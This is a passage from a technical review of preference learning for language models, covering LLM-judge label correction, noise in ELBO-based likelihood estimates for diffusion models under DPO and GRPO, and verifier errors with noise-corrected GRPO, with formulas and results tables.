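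When people label only a small share of the pool, the variance that selection adds is proportional to the average of $(Z-\hat Z)^2/\pi$. For a fixed number of human labels, this variance is smallest when $\pi$ is proportional to the square root of the expected value of $(Z-\hat Z)^2$. If the judge disagrees with people on 5% of pairs in one half of the pool and 45% in the other, people should label three times as many pairs from the second half, which reduces the variance by a fifth compared with equal selection. Sending people only the pairs on which several judges disagree would be a mistake, because people would never see the errors that the judges share. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) develops a version that remains valid for leaderboards where the next pair of models depends on earlier votes.

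Du and colleagues instead choose which pairs the judge should label, and use a separate human sample as an anchor. They model the judge's log odds as the human reward gap plus a bias that depends on features of the pair. If two responses differ only in length and the judge's length bias is unknown, its verdict provides information only about the sum of that bias and the weight humans place on length. Their method, NAOD, discounts information that could equally reflect bias and prioritizes the reward errors that would change the policy most.

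In tests on Chatbot Arena data with 17 judges, 32 to 512 human labels and 256 to 1,024 judge labels, NAOD's regret averaged 0.0020. Regret is the loss from optimizing the learned reward instead of a reference reward fitted to other human data. It averaged 0.0028 for the same method without the discount for bias, 0.0049 for randomly chosen pairs, and 0.018 for human labels alone. The learned reward predicted human choices about equally well with NAOD (58.3% accuracy) and with random pairs (58.2%). The label budgets don't include the 8,575 earlier human–judge comparisons NAOD used to learn what the biases look like. In simulations with little such data, the version without the discount did better.

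### When human labels alone are as good

In a Bradley–Terry fit, each human-labeled pair affects the weights through $(Z-p)x$, where $p$ is the model's predicted probability. The correction changes this term to $(Z-\hat Z)x$. If the model's features fully explain people's preferences, then at the true weights $Z$ differs from $p$ only by chance, which no judge can predict. The gap between $\hat Z$ and $p$ then only adds variance, so by the usual large-sample formula, the best weight on the judge is zero, however large the pool.

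A judge helps if it detects qualities that people care about and the reward model's features miss. It may also help when a large network has too few human labels to learn from, which may be the case in the experiments by Pham and colleagues. Their convergence bound shrinks as the total number of pairs grows, but it assumes that people label a fixed share of them, so the number of human labels grows too. The bound therefore doesn't establish an advantage over using human labels alone. DIAL and NAOD can gain more from a judge because they assume its errors have a particular structure, but they can be biased if that assumption is wrong.

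Human labels alone can also give better estimates than human labels combined with a judge's when the judge is only moderately accurate. Wang and Li used 450 human labels to estimate how the types of protest events vary by year and region. The typical error was 5.19 percentage points with human labels alone and 5.21 to 5.40 after adding corrected labels from three language models. Using the models' probabilities instead of their single best guesses, which takes little extra work, reduced the error to between 4.38 and 4.53.

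Dorner and colleagues prove that if a judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, an unbiased correction of its right-or-wrong verdicts can reduce the number of human labels needed by at most half. The reductions in their experiments were usually smaller.

A method that relies on the judges' consensus loses its advantage over human labels alone as those labels accumulate. With 20 chatbots and $n$ human comparisons, Cai and colleagues show that fitting scores to the human comparisons alone adds about $19/(2n)$ to the expected log loss. The simple version of DIAL adds $1/(2n)$ plus a fixed amount for the mismatch between people and the consensus. If that fixed amount is 0.005 per comparison, using human labels alone is better beyond 1,800 comparisons.

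With very few human labels, removing the bias may leave an estimate too noisy to use. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) tested 2,361 social science hypotheses with labels from 18 language models. Tests that used only 100 human labels gave false positives about 10% of the time, compared with 30 to 40% for tests that mixed human and model labels without correction. Corrections brought false positives down to the intended rate, but they made the tests miss up to 60 percentage points more of the real effects. The same trade-off applies when a reward model learns weak preferences, such as a mild dislike of padding.

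## Noise in estimates of the policy's own likelihoods

DPO can learn the wrong reward gaps even from perfect labels if it has only estimates of the policy's likelihoods, as with diffusion language models. Noise in these estimates enters the loss inside the sigmoid, where it tends to make the learned gaps too large. In reinforcement learning, the same noise enters an exponential, where it can do more damage.

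### Why diffusion models only estimate likelihoods

A masked diffusion model starts with every token of a response hidden and fills them in over many steps, in random order. The probability of a response is an average over all possible orders, and a 100-token response has about $10^{158}$ of them.

Suppose the model produces a two-token response with probability 0.20 when it fills in the first token first, and 0.05 when it fills in the second token first. The true probability is the average, 0.125, and its logarithm is −2.08. The ELBO averages the two logarithms, which gives −2.30, so it is 0.22 below the true log-likelihood even when computed exactly.

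The ELBO is useful because random sampling can estimate it. The procedure, described in *LLaDA 1.5* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), is to hide a random share of the tokens, add up the log-probabilities the model gives them, and divide by the share hidden. In the example, suppose the model gives the two tokens probabilities of 0.4 and 0.1 when both are hidden, and gives either token 0.5 when it can see the other. Hiding both tokens yields $\log 0.4+\log 0.1=-3.22$, and hiding one yields $2\log 0.5=-1.39$. If the two cases are equally likely, the average is the ELBO, −2.30, but each draw misses it by 0.92. More draws reduce this sampling noise but not the gap of 0.22.

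Zhu and colleagues consider the gap between the ELBO and the true log-likelihood negligible in a well-trained model. The DPO score uses differences between the policy's ELBOs and the reference policy's, so the gap cancels if it is the same for both. Hu, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *GenPO++*, point out in work on robot control that the gaps of two policies do not always cancel. In the two-token example, training might change the probabilities for the two orders from 0.20 and 0.05 to 0.24 and 0.01. The response would be as likely as before, but its ELBO would fall from −2.30 to −3.02. Training can therefore lower the ELBO of a rejected response without making the response less likely. Bie, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLaDA2.0*, describe a method called Sandwich Policy Gradient that guards against this by lowering an upper bound on the likelihood of bad responses while raising the lower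 bound for good ones.

### Noise inside the sigmoid

Let $s$ be the policy's implied reward gap in favor of the chosen response, computed from exact ELBOs, and let $\hat s=s+U$ be its estimate, where the noise $U$ has mean zero and variance $v$. The function $-\log\sigma(s)$ has curvature $\sigma(s)\sigma(-s)$, so the expansion for the Jensen gap gives

$$\mathbb{E}[-\log\sigma(\hat s)]\approx-\log\sigma(s)+\tfrac12\,\sigma(s)\,\sigma(-s)\,v.$$

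The noise raises the expected loss whatever its distribution, because $-\log\sigma$ curves upward everywhere. The formula approximates the size of the increase. At $s=0$ and $v=1$ it gives 0.125, while numerical integration with Gaussian noise gives 0.113. At $v=4$ the formula gives 0.50 and numerical integration gives 0.37.

Bram Wallace and coauthors deliberately used this inequality in 2023, when they adapted DPO to image generators as Diffusion-DPO. Their intended loss has an average over denoising steps inside $\log\sigma$, which takes a lot of compute to evaluate. They used Jensen's inequality to move the average outside, so training needs only one random step per pair. The result is an upper bound on the intended loss, and minimizing it amounts to training on estimates of the score from a single draw.

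An increase in the loss would do no harm if it were the same everywhere, but it depends on $s$ and so moves the minimum. Without noise, each pair pulls on the score with weight $\sigma(-s)$. With Gaussian noise of fixed variance, the average weight is about

$$\sigma\!\left(-\frac{s}{k}\right),\qquad k=\sqrt{1+\pi v/8}.$$

At $v=4$, $k$ is 1.60. For a pair that the policy ranks correctly with $s=2$, the weight rises from 0.12 to 0.22, so training keeps widening a gap that it would otherwise barely change. If the policy ranks the pair wrongly, with $s=-2$, the weight falls from 0.88 to 0.78 and training corrects the mistake more slowly.

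Suppose 75% of annotators choose $y_1$ over $y_2$. Without noise, training settles at a gap of $\log 3$, or 1.10, where votes for $y_1$ have weight 0.25 and votes for $y_2$ have weight 0.75. Noise with $v=4$ changes these weights to 0.34 and 0.66. The votes for $y_1$ then have more total effect than the votes for $y_2$, so the gap grows until $s/k=1.10$, at $s=1.76$. Numerical integration gives a final gap of 1.78.

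Annotator noise has the opposite effect. When annotators misjudge a gap, their errors pull the recorded votes toward an even split, so the fit divides the true gap by the same factor $k$. Noise in the policy's estimates instead pulls the model's predictions toward an even split, so the policy has to multiply its gap by $k$ to match the votes. The policy overshoots under any symmetric noise with fixed variance, but the factor $k$ relies on Gaussian noise and on the Gaussian approximation to the logistic curve.

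In the earlier example, where the ELBO estimates had a variance of 6.7 and $\beta=0.1$, the noise in the score had $v=0.27$, so the overshoot would be only 5%. A larger $\beta$ would compensate for the overshoot if every pair had the same $v$, but estimates for long responses are usually noisier. If $v$ is 4 for a pair of long responses and 0.25 for a pair of short ones, the first gap is 60% too large and the second only 5%, even if annotators were split in the same proportion on both pairs.

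### When the noise depends on the policy

The overshoot assumes that training can widen the gap without changing the noise. If $v$ depends on the policy, the gradient of the expected loss contains an extra term, approximately

$$\tfrac12\,\sigma(s)\,\sigma(-s)\,\nabla v.$$

If two policies have the same gap, training then favors the one whose estimates vary less. Training can therefore lower the loss by making a policy's predictions more even across different choices of hidden tokens, which is unrelated to what annotators want.

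This term can reverse the overshoot. Suppose the standard deviation of the noise is always half the gap. Widening the gap then also increases the noise, and with 75% of votes for $y_1$ the fitted gap is about 0.90 instead of 1.10. This resembles classical attenuation, in which a larger coefficient on a noisy predictor also magnifies its errors. A developer therefore has to measure $v$ at several points during training to know whether the noise widens or narrows the fitted gap.

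### Variance-reduced preference optimization

Zhu and colleagues trained LLaDA 1.5, a diffusion language model with 8 billion parameters, using variance-reduced preference optimization (VRPO), a version of DPO. They prove that the bias in the loss is at most the average of $\sqrt v$ over the pairs, and that the estimates add at most $4v$ of variance, on average, to the loss on a single pair. (Their formula for the bias drops the loss's minus sign, which would make the bias negative.) Both bounds are loose. The curvature of $-\log\sigma$ never exceeds one quarter, so the bias is at most $v/8$, which is a tighter bound when $v$ is below 64. The factor of 4 in the variance bound is unnecessary because $\log\sigma$ never changes faster than its input.

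Their bound on the gradient's bias has two parts, one that grows with the standard deviation of the score and one that grows with the standard deviation of the score's gradient. VRPO is designed to reduce both.

It starts by averaging more draws for each ELBO, eight by default. It also spreads them differently. Each draw involves two random choices: what share of the tokens to hide, and which ones. With $n_t$ shares and $n_y$ choices of tokens at each share, the variance of the estimate is

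$$\frac{V_t}{n_t}+\frac{V_y}{n_t n_y},$$

where $V_t$ is the variance between shares and $V_y$ the variance within a share. If $V_t=6$ and $V_y=2$, a budget of four draws gives a variance of 2.0 when each uses a new share, and 6.5 when all four use the same one. One draw per share is always best for a fixed budget.

Finally, VRPO uses the same random draws for the policy and the reference policy. The same hidden tokens tend to be hard for both models to predict, so their errors are similar and largely cancel when one estimate is subtracted from the other. Zhu and colleagues call this antithetic sampling, although statisticians usually call it common random numbers. At the start of training, when the two models are identical, the noise in the score is exactly zero. Noise appears only as the policy moves away from the reference, so sharing draws may also turn the overshoot into the undershoot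 described above.

The table shows some of their ablations. GSM8K tests school mathematics, HumanEval tests programming, IFEval tests instruction following, and Arena-Hard tests open-ended conversation. The gradient variance is for a single layer of the model.

| Training | Score variance | Gradient variance | GSM8K | HumanEval | IFEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | – | – | 78.6 | 49.4 | 62.2 | 10.0 |
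| 1 draw, shared | 44.0 | 13.0 | 80.1 | 50.6 | 63.9 | 13.5 |
| 4 draws at one share, shared | 7.3 | 4.7 | 81.4 | 48.2 | 64.8 | 13.8 |
| 4 draws at four shares, shared | 2.2 | 2.5 | 82.8 | 51.2 | 66.1 | 13.9 |
| 4 draws at four shares, not shared | 2,183.7 | 10.6 | 82.0 | 47.0 | 65.8 | 15.6 |
| 8 draws at eight shares, shared | 1.0 | 1.6 | 83.3 | 52.4 | 66.2 | 14.3 |

The main result for LLaDA 1.5 is the difference between the first and last rows, which is 4.7 points on GSM8K and 4.3 on Arena-Hard. Much of this gain comes from DPO itself, trained on 350,000 preference pairs. Training with a single noisy draw already gains 3.5 points on Arena-Hard. On GSM8K it gains only 1.5, and using more draws accounts for the rest. Zhu and colleagues also tuned the decoding settings separately for the original model and LLaDA 1.5, so some of the difference could come from decoding.

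Sharing draws between the policy and the reference policy cuts the variance of the score by a factor of about 1,000, which implies a correlation of roughly 0.999 between their errors. Yet the model trained without sharing did better than the one-draw model on eight of the nine benchmarks in the full comparison, although its score variance was 50 times as large. It also had the best result on Arena-Hard. Zhu and colleagues suggest that separate draws may expose the model to more varied data.

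Another explanation is that the overshoot takes time to develop. With a score variance of 2,184, $k$ is about 29, and a 75% majority would eventually produce a gap of 32. But Zhu and colleagues made only one pass through the data, at a low learning rate, so training probably stopped far short of that gap. Until the gap develops, the noise mainly gives every pair an average weight near one half, whether or not the policy already ranks it correctly, which is inefficient but still moves the policy in the right direction. The variance of the gradient matters from the first step, and sharing draws does not reduce the noise in the score's own gradient, because the reference policy does not change during training.

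These comparisons are too small to be conclusive. HumanEval has 164 problems, so the drop from 51.2 to 47.0 without sharing is seven problems. The variance measurements are also rough. The average of four independent draws should have a quarter of the variance of one draw, but the table shows a drop from 44.0 to 2.2, a factor of 20. Either the variance estimates are imprecise, or they come from policies that had moved different distances from the reference.

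Eight draws multiply the computation for preference training by about eight, though Zhu and colleagues put the total at under 0.5% of the computation for pretraining. Bie and colleagues used one draw per ELBO and 1.5 million preference pairs when they trained the LLaDA2.0 models, the larger of which has 100 billion parameters. More pairs average out the scatter in the gradient, but they can't remove the Jensen gap, which is present in every pair. A smaller $\beta$ reduces the gap, because $v$ is proportional to $\beta^2$. Bie and colleagues used 0.1, half the value in LLaDA 1.5, which cuts $v$ to a quarter for the same noise in the ELBOs.

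### Learning from single ratings

Many users rate responses one at a time, with a thumbs up or down, instead of comparing two. Jindal, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization*, adapt a method for such ratings, Kahneman–Tversky optimization (KTO), to diffusion models. Their version compares each response's score, the policy's ELBO minus the reference policy's, with the average score in the batch. The loss for a good response is

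$$\lambda\big(1-\sigma(\beta(\hat r-\hat b))\big),$$

where $\hat r$ is the estimated score, $\hat b$ the batch average and $\lambda$ a weight for good responses. For bad responses, the difference changes sign and the weight may differ.

This loss uses $\sigma$ where DPO uses $\log\sigma$. The sigmoid curves upward below zero and downward above it, so the Jensen gap changes sign at zero. Noise raises the expected loss for responses already on the correct side of the batch average and lowers it for the rest. It also gives more weight in training to responses the policy has already learned. With noise of variance 4 in the sigmoid's input, the slope that weights each response falls from 0.25 to about 0.16 at the batch average and rises from 0.045 to about 0.07 at an input of 3.

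Jindal and colleagues split the bias in the gradient into two parts. For one batch, their bound is

$$\lambda_{\max}\frac{\beta^2}{6\sqrt3}\,\sqrt{\Psi}\;\bar G+\lambda_{\max}\frac{\beta}{4}\,\sqrt{\bar v_\nabla}.$$

Here $\lambda_{\max}$ is the larger of the two weights and $\bar G$ bounds the size of each score's gradient. The first part comes from noise in each response's weight, and $\Psi$ is the average variance of the scores after subtracting the batch average. The second part comes from noise in the score gradients, whose variance is $\bar v_\nabla$.

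Errors in the gradients average to zero, so they would cause no bias if the weights were exact or had independent errors. They cause bias because the same random draws produce both the weight and the gradient, which makes their errors correlated. Using separate draws would remove this part of the bias but require more computation.

Subtracting the batch average removes any error that all responses in the batch share. Jindal and colleagues therefore suggest using the same random draws for the whole batch, but they leave this for future work. They do use the same draws for the policy and the reference policy. In comparisons scored by an automated judge, their trained model beat its starting model 65.9% of the time on one dataset and 62.3% on another. As with LLaDA 1.5, these figures include the benefit of preference training itself.

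### Estimated ratios in reinforcement learning

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a popular reinforcement learning method for language models, generates several responses to each prompt and scores them. A response's advantage $A$ is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training usually makes several updates with the same responses, so the current policy comes to differ from the one that generated them. GRPO corrects for this by multiplying the advantage by the response's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that generated it.

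A diffusion model has to estimate this ratio, usually as

$$\hat\rho=\exp\big(\hat B_{\text{new}}-\hat B_{\text{old}}\big),$$

where $\hat B$ is an ELBO estimate. If the exponent has Gaussian noise of variance $v$, the average ratio is too large by a factor of $\exp(v/2)$, which is 1.65 at $v=1$. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient and Stable Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Language Models*, warn that noisy ELBOs lead to overestimated ratios and unstable updates. They prove bounds on the resulting bias and variance, on the assumption that the exponent never exceeds a fixed size. The ELBO's own gap also enters the ratio. If it shrinks by 0.2 between the two policies, the ratio is too large by 22%, however many draws go into the estimate.

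If all ratios were inflated equally, the updates would be larger, and a lower learning rate would compensate, but unequal noise changes the relative weight of responses. With $v=1$ for long responses and 0.25 for short ones, a long response gets 46% more weight than a short one with the same advantage. The noise also makes training less efficient, because a few very large ratios dominate the average. At $v=1$, a batch carries about as much information as one 37% of its size with exact ratios.

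GRPO limits large ratios by clipping. With the common limits of 0.8 and 1.2, a good response ($A>0$) stops affecting the gradient once its ratio exceeds 1.2, and a bad response ($A<0$) stops once its ratio falls below 0.8. Noise has very different effects under these two rules. The table gives the average weight of a response in the gradient when the true ratio is 1, calculated from the lognormal distribution. The calculation ignores the correlation between the noise in the ratio and the noise in its gradient.

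| Noise variance | No clipping | Good response, clipped | Bad response, clipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.01 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| 0.25 | 1.13 | 0.51 | 0.94 |
| 1 | 1.65 | 0.34 | 1.47 |

Clipping removes the overestimated ratios of good responses but keeps those of bad ones. At $v=1$, a bad response has more than four times the influence of a response that is good by the same amount, so the policy learns mostly what to avoid. Some software adds a second limit for bad responses, but it applies only to much larger ratios.

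### Reducing the damage to ratios

Averaging more draws is the simplest remedy. Averaging eight draws reduces $v$ from 1 to 0.125 and the inflation from 65% to 6%, but it takes eight times as much computation.

Sharing draws between the current and old policies requires no extra computation. It makes the ratio exactly 1 at the first update, when the two policies are identical, and noise builds up only as they diverge. *V-GRPO* (Wang, Mao and Yeung-Levy, 2026), a paper on image generators, also uses the same draws for every image generated from a prompt. An error that multiplies all the ratios in a group by the same factor changes only the size of the update, not the relative weight of the images. The paper also divides the noise levels into equal intervals and takes one draw from each, so the draws don't land mostly at one end. Together with an adaptive weighting of the loss and limits on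 the size of each update, these changes made a previously unstable method work. The resulting method reached an average reward of 1.45 on a text-to-image task, compared with 1.41 for a leading method that follows the generation process step by step.

Another way to reduce the noise is to estimate the likelihood of fewer tokens. Liu and colleagues fix 5% of a response's tokens in advance, using text that the model generated earlier, and skip some of the last denoising steps. They prove that this lowers the variance of the ELBO estimate. Training took 13.1% less time than with the fastest alternative, and accuracy on logic puzzles improved by up to 81.7% in relative terms. But leaving out 5% of the tokens should lower the variance only a little, so much of the improvement may come from generating different responses.

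A developer who knows $v$, or estimates it from the variation between a response's draws, can also subtract $v/2$ from the exponent. If the noise is Gaussian, this makes the average ratio correct. However, the ratios still vary just as much relative to their average, and clipping still treats good and bad responses differently. At $v=1$, the average weight becomes 0.38 for good responses and 0.77 for bad ones, so bad responses still have twice the influence. For DPO, the developer can similarly subtract $\tfrac12\sigma(\hat s)\sigma(-\hat s)v$ from the loss, which removes the leading term of the Jensen gap but works poorly when $v$ is large.

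The remaining option is to drop the ratio. *Ratio-Free Policy Optimization*, by Xie, Boluki and colleagues (2026), trains on the advantage times the log-probability of the response. If a diffusion model used an ELBO estimate for the log-probability, the noise would average out, because the objective would be linear in the estimate. But dropping the ratio introduces a different bias, which grows as the policy moves away from the one that generated the responses. To limit this bias, Xie and colleagues stop updating any token whose probability has already changed by more than 0.1 in the intended direction.

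They also tested the method on ordinary language models, where the noise comes from drift rather than ELBOs. Starting from partly trained models, they compared each method's gradient with one computed from freshly generated responses. After 16 or more updates on the same batch, the ratio-free gradient had a mean squared error up to 2.5 times lower. After four to eight updates, GRPO's gradient was more accurate in one of the two tests. Dropping the ratio therefore helps when the ratios are unreliable but can hurt when they are accurate.

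The part of a method that matters most may depend on the task. Choi, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found in *Rethinking the Design Space of Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models* that, for image generators, the choice of likelihood estimator mattered more than the choice of loss. ELBOs computed from the finished image worked better than estimates that follow each generation step. Removing clipping made almost no difference, as we would expect from the table above if the noise in their ratios was small.

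### Mismatched software in ordinary language models

A model that writes one token at a time can compute its likelihoods exactly, but reinforcement learning systems often use one program to generate responses and another to train the model. Xie and colleagues explain that even with identical weights, the two programs compute slightly different likelihoods because they differ in numerical precision and in how they calculate attention.

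These mismatches do not inflate the ratio on average. Let $q(y)$ be the probability of a response under the generating program and $p(y)$ its probability under the training program. Because the responses come from $q$, the average ratio is

$$\sum_y q(y)\,\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}=\sum_y p(y)=1.$$

If the log ratio is Gaussian with variance $v$, its mean has to be $-v/2$, which exactly offsets the inflation. ELBO noise lacks this property because it comes from extra random draws unrelated to which response the model generated. The mismatch still scatters the ratios, and clipping still distorts them, giving the same average weights as after subtracting $v/2$. Recomputing the probabilities does not help much either, because each program tends to repeat its own errors.

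Small differences per token can add up over a long response. Xie and colleagues found that after 31 updates on one batch, the probabilities of individual tokens had typically changed by about 1%, but the log ratio of a whole response had changed by 8.6 to 11.7 on average. Independent changes of 1% would add up to only about 0.6 over 4,096 tokens, so most of the changes probably went in the same direction. These figures measure the policy's drift rather than the software mismatch, but they show why methods that use the ratio of a whole response are more exposed to small per-token differences than methods that treat each token separately.

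To test the effect of the mismatch, Xie and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with GRPO and with their own method. In the default setup, the training program computed both probabilities in the ratio. In the alternative, the generating program computed the old probability, so the mismatch entered GRPO's ratio directly. Their method used the old probability only to decide which tokens to stop updating. The table shows the share of problems solved.

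| Method and updates per batch | Math, default | Math, mismatched | Coding, default | Coding, mismatched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, 8 | 0.861 | 0.718 | 0.384 | 0.041 |
| Ratio-free, 8 | 0.873 | 0.866 | 0.672 | 0.669 |
| GRPO, 32 | 0.824 | 0.786 | 0.235 | 0.294 |
| Ratio-free, 32 | 0.875 | 0.794 | 0.669 | 0.568 |

With eight updates per batch, the mismatch severely damaged GRPO but barely affected the ratio-free method. With 32 updates, it hurt both methods in mathematics and left them about equal. GRPO's higher coding score with the mismatch at 32 updates is misleading because that run was still collapsing and later fell below 0.05.

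The ratio seems to be the main weakness on coding. In a separate test with 32 updates and no mismatch, Xie and colleagues combined each objective with each method's way of limiting updates. On coding, both versions with the ratio collapsed and both without it remained stable. Most of the mismatched results are single runs on one model. All of them combine the mismatch with several updates per batch, so they don't show how much harm the mismatch would do alone.

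## Verifier errors in reinforcement learning

The rewards that GRPO uses can be wrong too. In mathematics and programming, they usually come from a verifier, a program that gives a response 1 if it passes a check and 0 if it fails. Let $f$ be the false-positive rate, the probability that a wrong response passes, and $m$ the false-negative rate, the probability that a correct response fails. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a synthesis of 58 studies, reports that on one mathematics benchmark a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones. A language model acting as the verifier rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones.

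### How much of the signal survives

The simplest assumption is that the verifier draws its errors afresh at each scoring, with probabilities that depend only on whether the response is correct. If $r$ is the true reward and $\tilde r$ the recorded one, then

$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde r\mid r]=f+J\,r,\qquad J=1-f-m.$$

The average reward is $f$ for a wrong response and $1-m$ for a correct one, so the gap between them shrinks from 1 to $J = 1-m-f$, known as Youden's index. $J$ is 0.90 for the rule-based checker above and 0.50 for the language model. If both error rates equal $\epsilon$, $J$ is $1-2\epsilon$, which is also the factor by which flipped choices shrink small reward gaps.

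A plain policy gradient moves the policy in the direction of the average of $\tilde r\,\nabla\log\pi(y)$. Substituting the formula gives

$$f\,\mathbb{E}[\nabla\log\pi(y)]+J\,\mathbb{E}[r\,\nabla\log\pi(y)].$$

The first term is zero because the policy's probabilities always sum to one. Noise therefore multiplies the expected gradient by $J$, which keeps its direction as long as $J$ is positive. When $J=0$, the policy learns nothing on average, and when $J$ is negative, it learns to give wrong answers.

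The scatter in the gradient does not shrink along with the signal. On a prompt that the policy solves half the time, estimating the gradient as precisely as with an error-free verifier takes about $1/J^2$ times as many responses, or four times as many at $J=0.5$. If $J$ varies between prompts, training gives less weight to the prompts with the least reliable verdicts. On prompts where $J$ is negative, training makes the policy worse, even if the average $J$ is positive.

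### What dividing by the standard deviation changes

Let $p$ be the policy's true success rate on a prompt, so that the recorded pass rate is $q=f+Jp$. Because GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, the advantages of correct and wrong responses in a large group differ on average by

$$\frac{J}{\sqrt{q(1-q)}},$$

as Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) show in *Rate or Fate?* With accurate rewards the difference would be $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. The table compares the two for $f=0.1$ and $m=0.2$, which give $J=0.7$.

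| True success rate | Recorded pass rate | Advantage gap, accurate | Advantage gap, noisy | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 13.5% | 4.59 | 2.05 | 45% |
| 50% | 45% | 2.00 | 1.41 | 70% |
| 95% | 76.5% | 4.59 | 1.65 | 36% |

GRPO divides by the standard deviation of each prompt's rewards, so noise changes how much each prompt counts. Without this division, every prompt would keep 70% of its signal, and a higher learning rate could make up for the loss. The division normally gives a larger advantage gap to prompts that the policy almost always fails or almost always solves, because their rewards vary little. Noise adds variance to exactly these prompts, so they lose most of that extra weight.

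Noise also produces updates on prompts the policy never solves. Accurate rewards for such a prompt are all zero, so GRPO makes no update. With a false-positive rate of 0.1, 57% of groups of eight answers contain at least one wrong answer that passes, and GRPO reinforces it. These updates cancel over many groups because each wrong answer is equally likely to pass, but they add variance.

### An unbiased reward, and why GRPO ignores it

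Solving the formula for the expected reward suggests a correction:

$$\hat r=\frac{\tilde r-f}{1-f-m}.$$

The corrected reward is unbiased because its average given the true reward $r$ is $(f+Jr-f)/J=r$. At the error rates in the table, it is 1.29 for a pass and −0.14 for a failure. A wrong response then receives $0.1\times1.29-0.9\times0.14=0$ on average, and a correct one receives $0.8\times1.29-0.2\times0.14=1$. The unbiased loss for flipped preference labels uses the same method.

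The correction has no effect in ordinary GRPO because it leaves the advantages unchanged. It subtracts one constant from every reward and divides the result by another. GRPO then subtracts the group average, which cancels the first constant, and divides by the group's standard deviation, which cancels the second because the correction scaled the standard deviation by the same factor.

El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2026), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, get round this by changing the divisor. Their simpler version uses Dr. GRPO, a variant that subtracts the average but skips the division. The other version keeps a division but replaces the recorded variance with an estimate of the true one. The variance of the corrected rewards is

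$$p(1-p)+\frac{p\,m(1-m)+(1-p)\,f(1-f)}{J^2},$$

and subtracting an estimate of the second term leaves an estimate of $p(1-p)$, which they call $Z$.

Their algorithm divides by $Z$, although standardization requires dividing by its square root. As written, the algorithm gives a prompt with a 5% success rate an advantage gap 5.3 times that of a prompt with a 50% success rate, whereas the square root would make it 2.3 times. $Z$ is also unreliable in small groups. For one of their reward models, with $f=0.02$ and $m=0.39$, a group in which four of five answers pass gives $Z=-0.32$, which would reverse the update. When all five answers are correct, exactly four pass 27% of the time, so the method needs a lower limit on $Z$.

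### Experiments with noise-corrected GRPO

El Mansouri and colleagues first added random errors to accurate rewards on the GSM8K mathematics problems. The table shows the final accuracy with Dr. GRPO. With accurate rewards, the Qwen model reached 74.3% and the Llama model 65.7%.

| $f$, $m$ | $J$ | Qwen3-0.6B, uncorrected | Qwen3-0.6B, corrected | Llama-3.2-1B, uncorrected | Llama-3.2-1B, corrected |
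|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05, 0.15 | 0.8 | 71.1 | 71.8 | 60.1 | 70.6 |
| 0.1, 0.2 | 0.7 | 69.4 | 71.2 | 59.8 | 71.0 |
| 0.2, 0.3 | 0.5 | 65.9 | 70.6 | 53.0 | 68.5 |
| 0.3, 0.4 | 0.3 | 62.2 | 68.3 | 50.2 | 54.7 |
| 0.4, 0.5 | 0.1 | 48.4 | 56.3 | 35.0 | 38.5 |

They then used existing reward models as verifiers, counting a positive score as a pass, and estimated the verifiers' error rates on labeled answers, half of which they had corrupted. The largest gain in mathematics was for the Llama model, which improved from 52.5% to 59.2%. On programming problems, where the reward model accepted 53% of wrong answers, the Qwen model improved from 9.0% to 10.5% and the Llama model from 8.6% to 8.7%.

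It is unclear how much of this comes from removing noise. In Dr. GRPO, subtracting the group average cancels $f$, so the correction only multiplies every advantage by $1/J$. This is equivalent to raising the learning rate by that factor and lowering $\beta$ to $J\beta$. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, describe an earlier correction by other researchers as effectively a change in learning rate. AdamW, the optimizer in these experiments, largely undoes constant rescaling of the gradient, so the correction mainly lowers $\beta$. For the 6.7-point gain, $\beta$ effectively falls from 0.01 to about 0.006. The natural comparison is an uncorrected run with $\beta$ tuned in the same way. The correction would do more if error rates differed between prompts and the developer estimated them separately, but these experiments used one pair of rates for all prompts.

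The Llama results also suggest that something other than noise removal contributed to the improvement. With $f=0.1$ and $m=0.2$, the corrected run beat the run with accurate rewards by 5.3 points, even though noisy rewards contain less information than accurate ones and rescaling cannot restore it. El Mansouri and colleagues suggest that the correction acts as a regularizer. Chance may also have contributed, since they used one fixed random seed.

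A test with ordinary GRPO, at $f=0.2$ and $m=0.1$, matches the algebra better. Correcting only the rewards gave 75.4%, compared with 75.7% without correction. Also dividing by $Z$ gave 77.9%, close to the 78.4% reached with accurate rewards.

### Does noise change the end point or only the speed?

El Mansouri and colleagues prove that training with noisy rewards converges to a strictly lower success rate than training with accurate ones. Rad and colleagues conclude that noise changes the speed of learning but not its outcome, as long as $J$ is positive. These results don't contradict each other because they describe different objectives.

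Rad and colleagues group the possible responses to a prompt into correct and wrong ones and follow the share of wrong ones, $u=1-p$, over many small GRPO steps. In the simplest case, with learning rate $\eta$,

$$\frac{du}{dt}=-\eta\,\frac{J}{\sqrt{q(1-q)}}\,u^2(1-u)^2.$$

When $J$ is positive, this equation allows $u$ to fall to zero. A KL penalty pulls the policy back toward the reference policy, and training settles where that pull balances the effect of the reward. Rad and colleagues show that a smaller $J$ moves this balance point closer to the reference policy.

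The proof by El Mansouri and colleagues includes a KL penalty from the start. Apart from a small constant added for stability, their end point satisfies

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}=\log\frac{p_{\mathrm{ref}}}{1-p_{\mathrm{ref}}}+\frac{J}{\beta\sqrt{q(1-q)}},$$

where $p_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference policy's success rate. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the last term grows without limit and $p$ approaches one for any positive $J$. The KL penalty therefore reconciles the two theorems.

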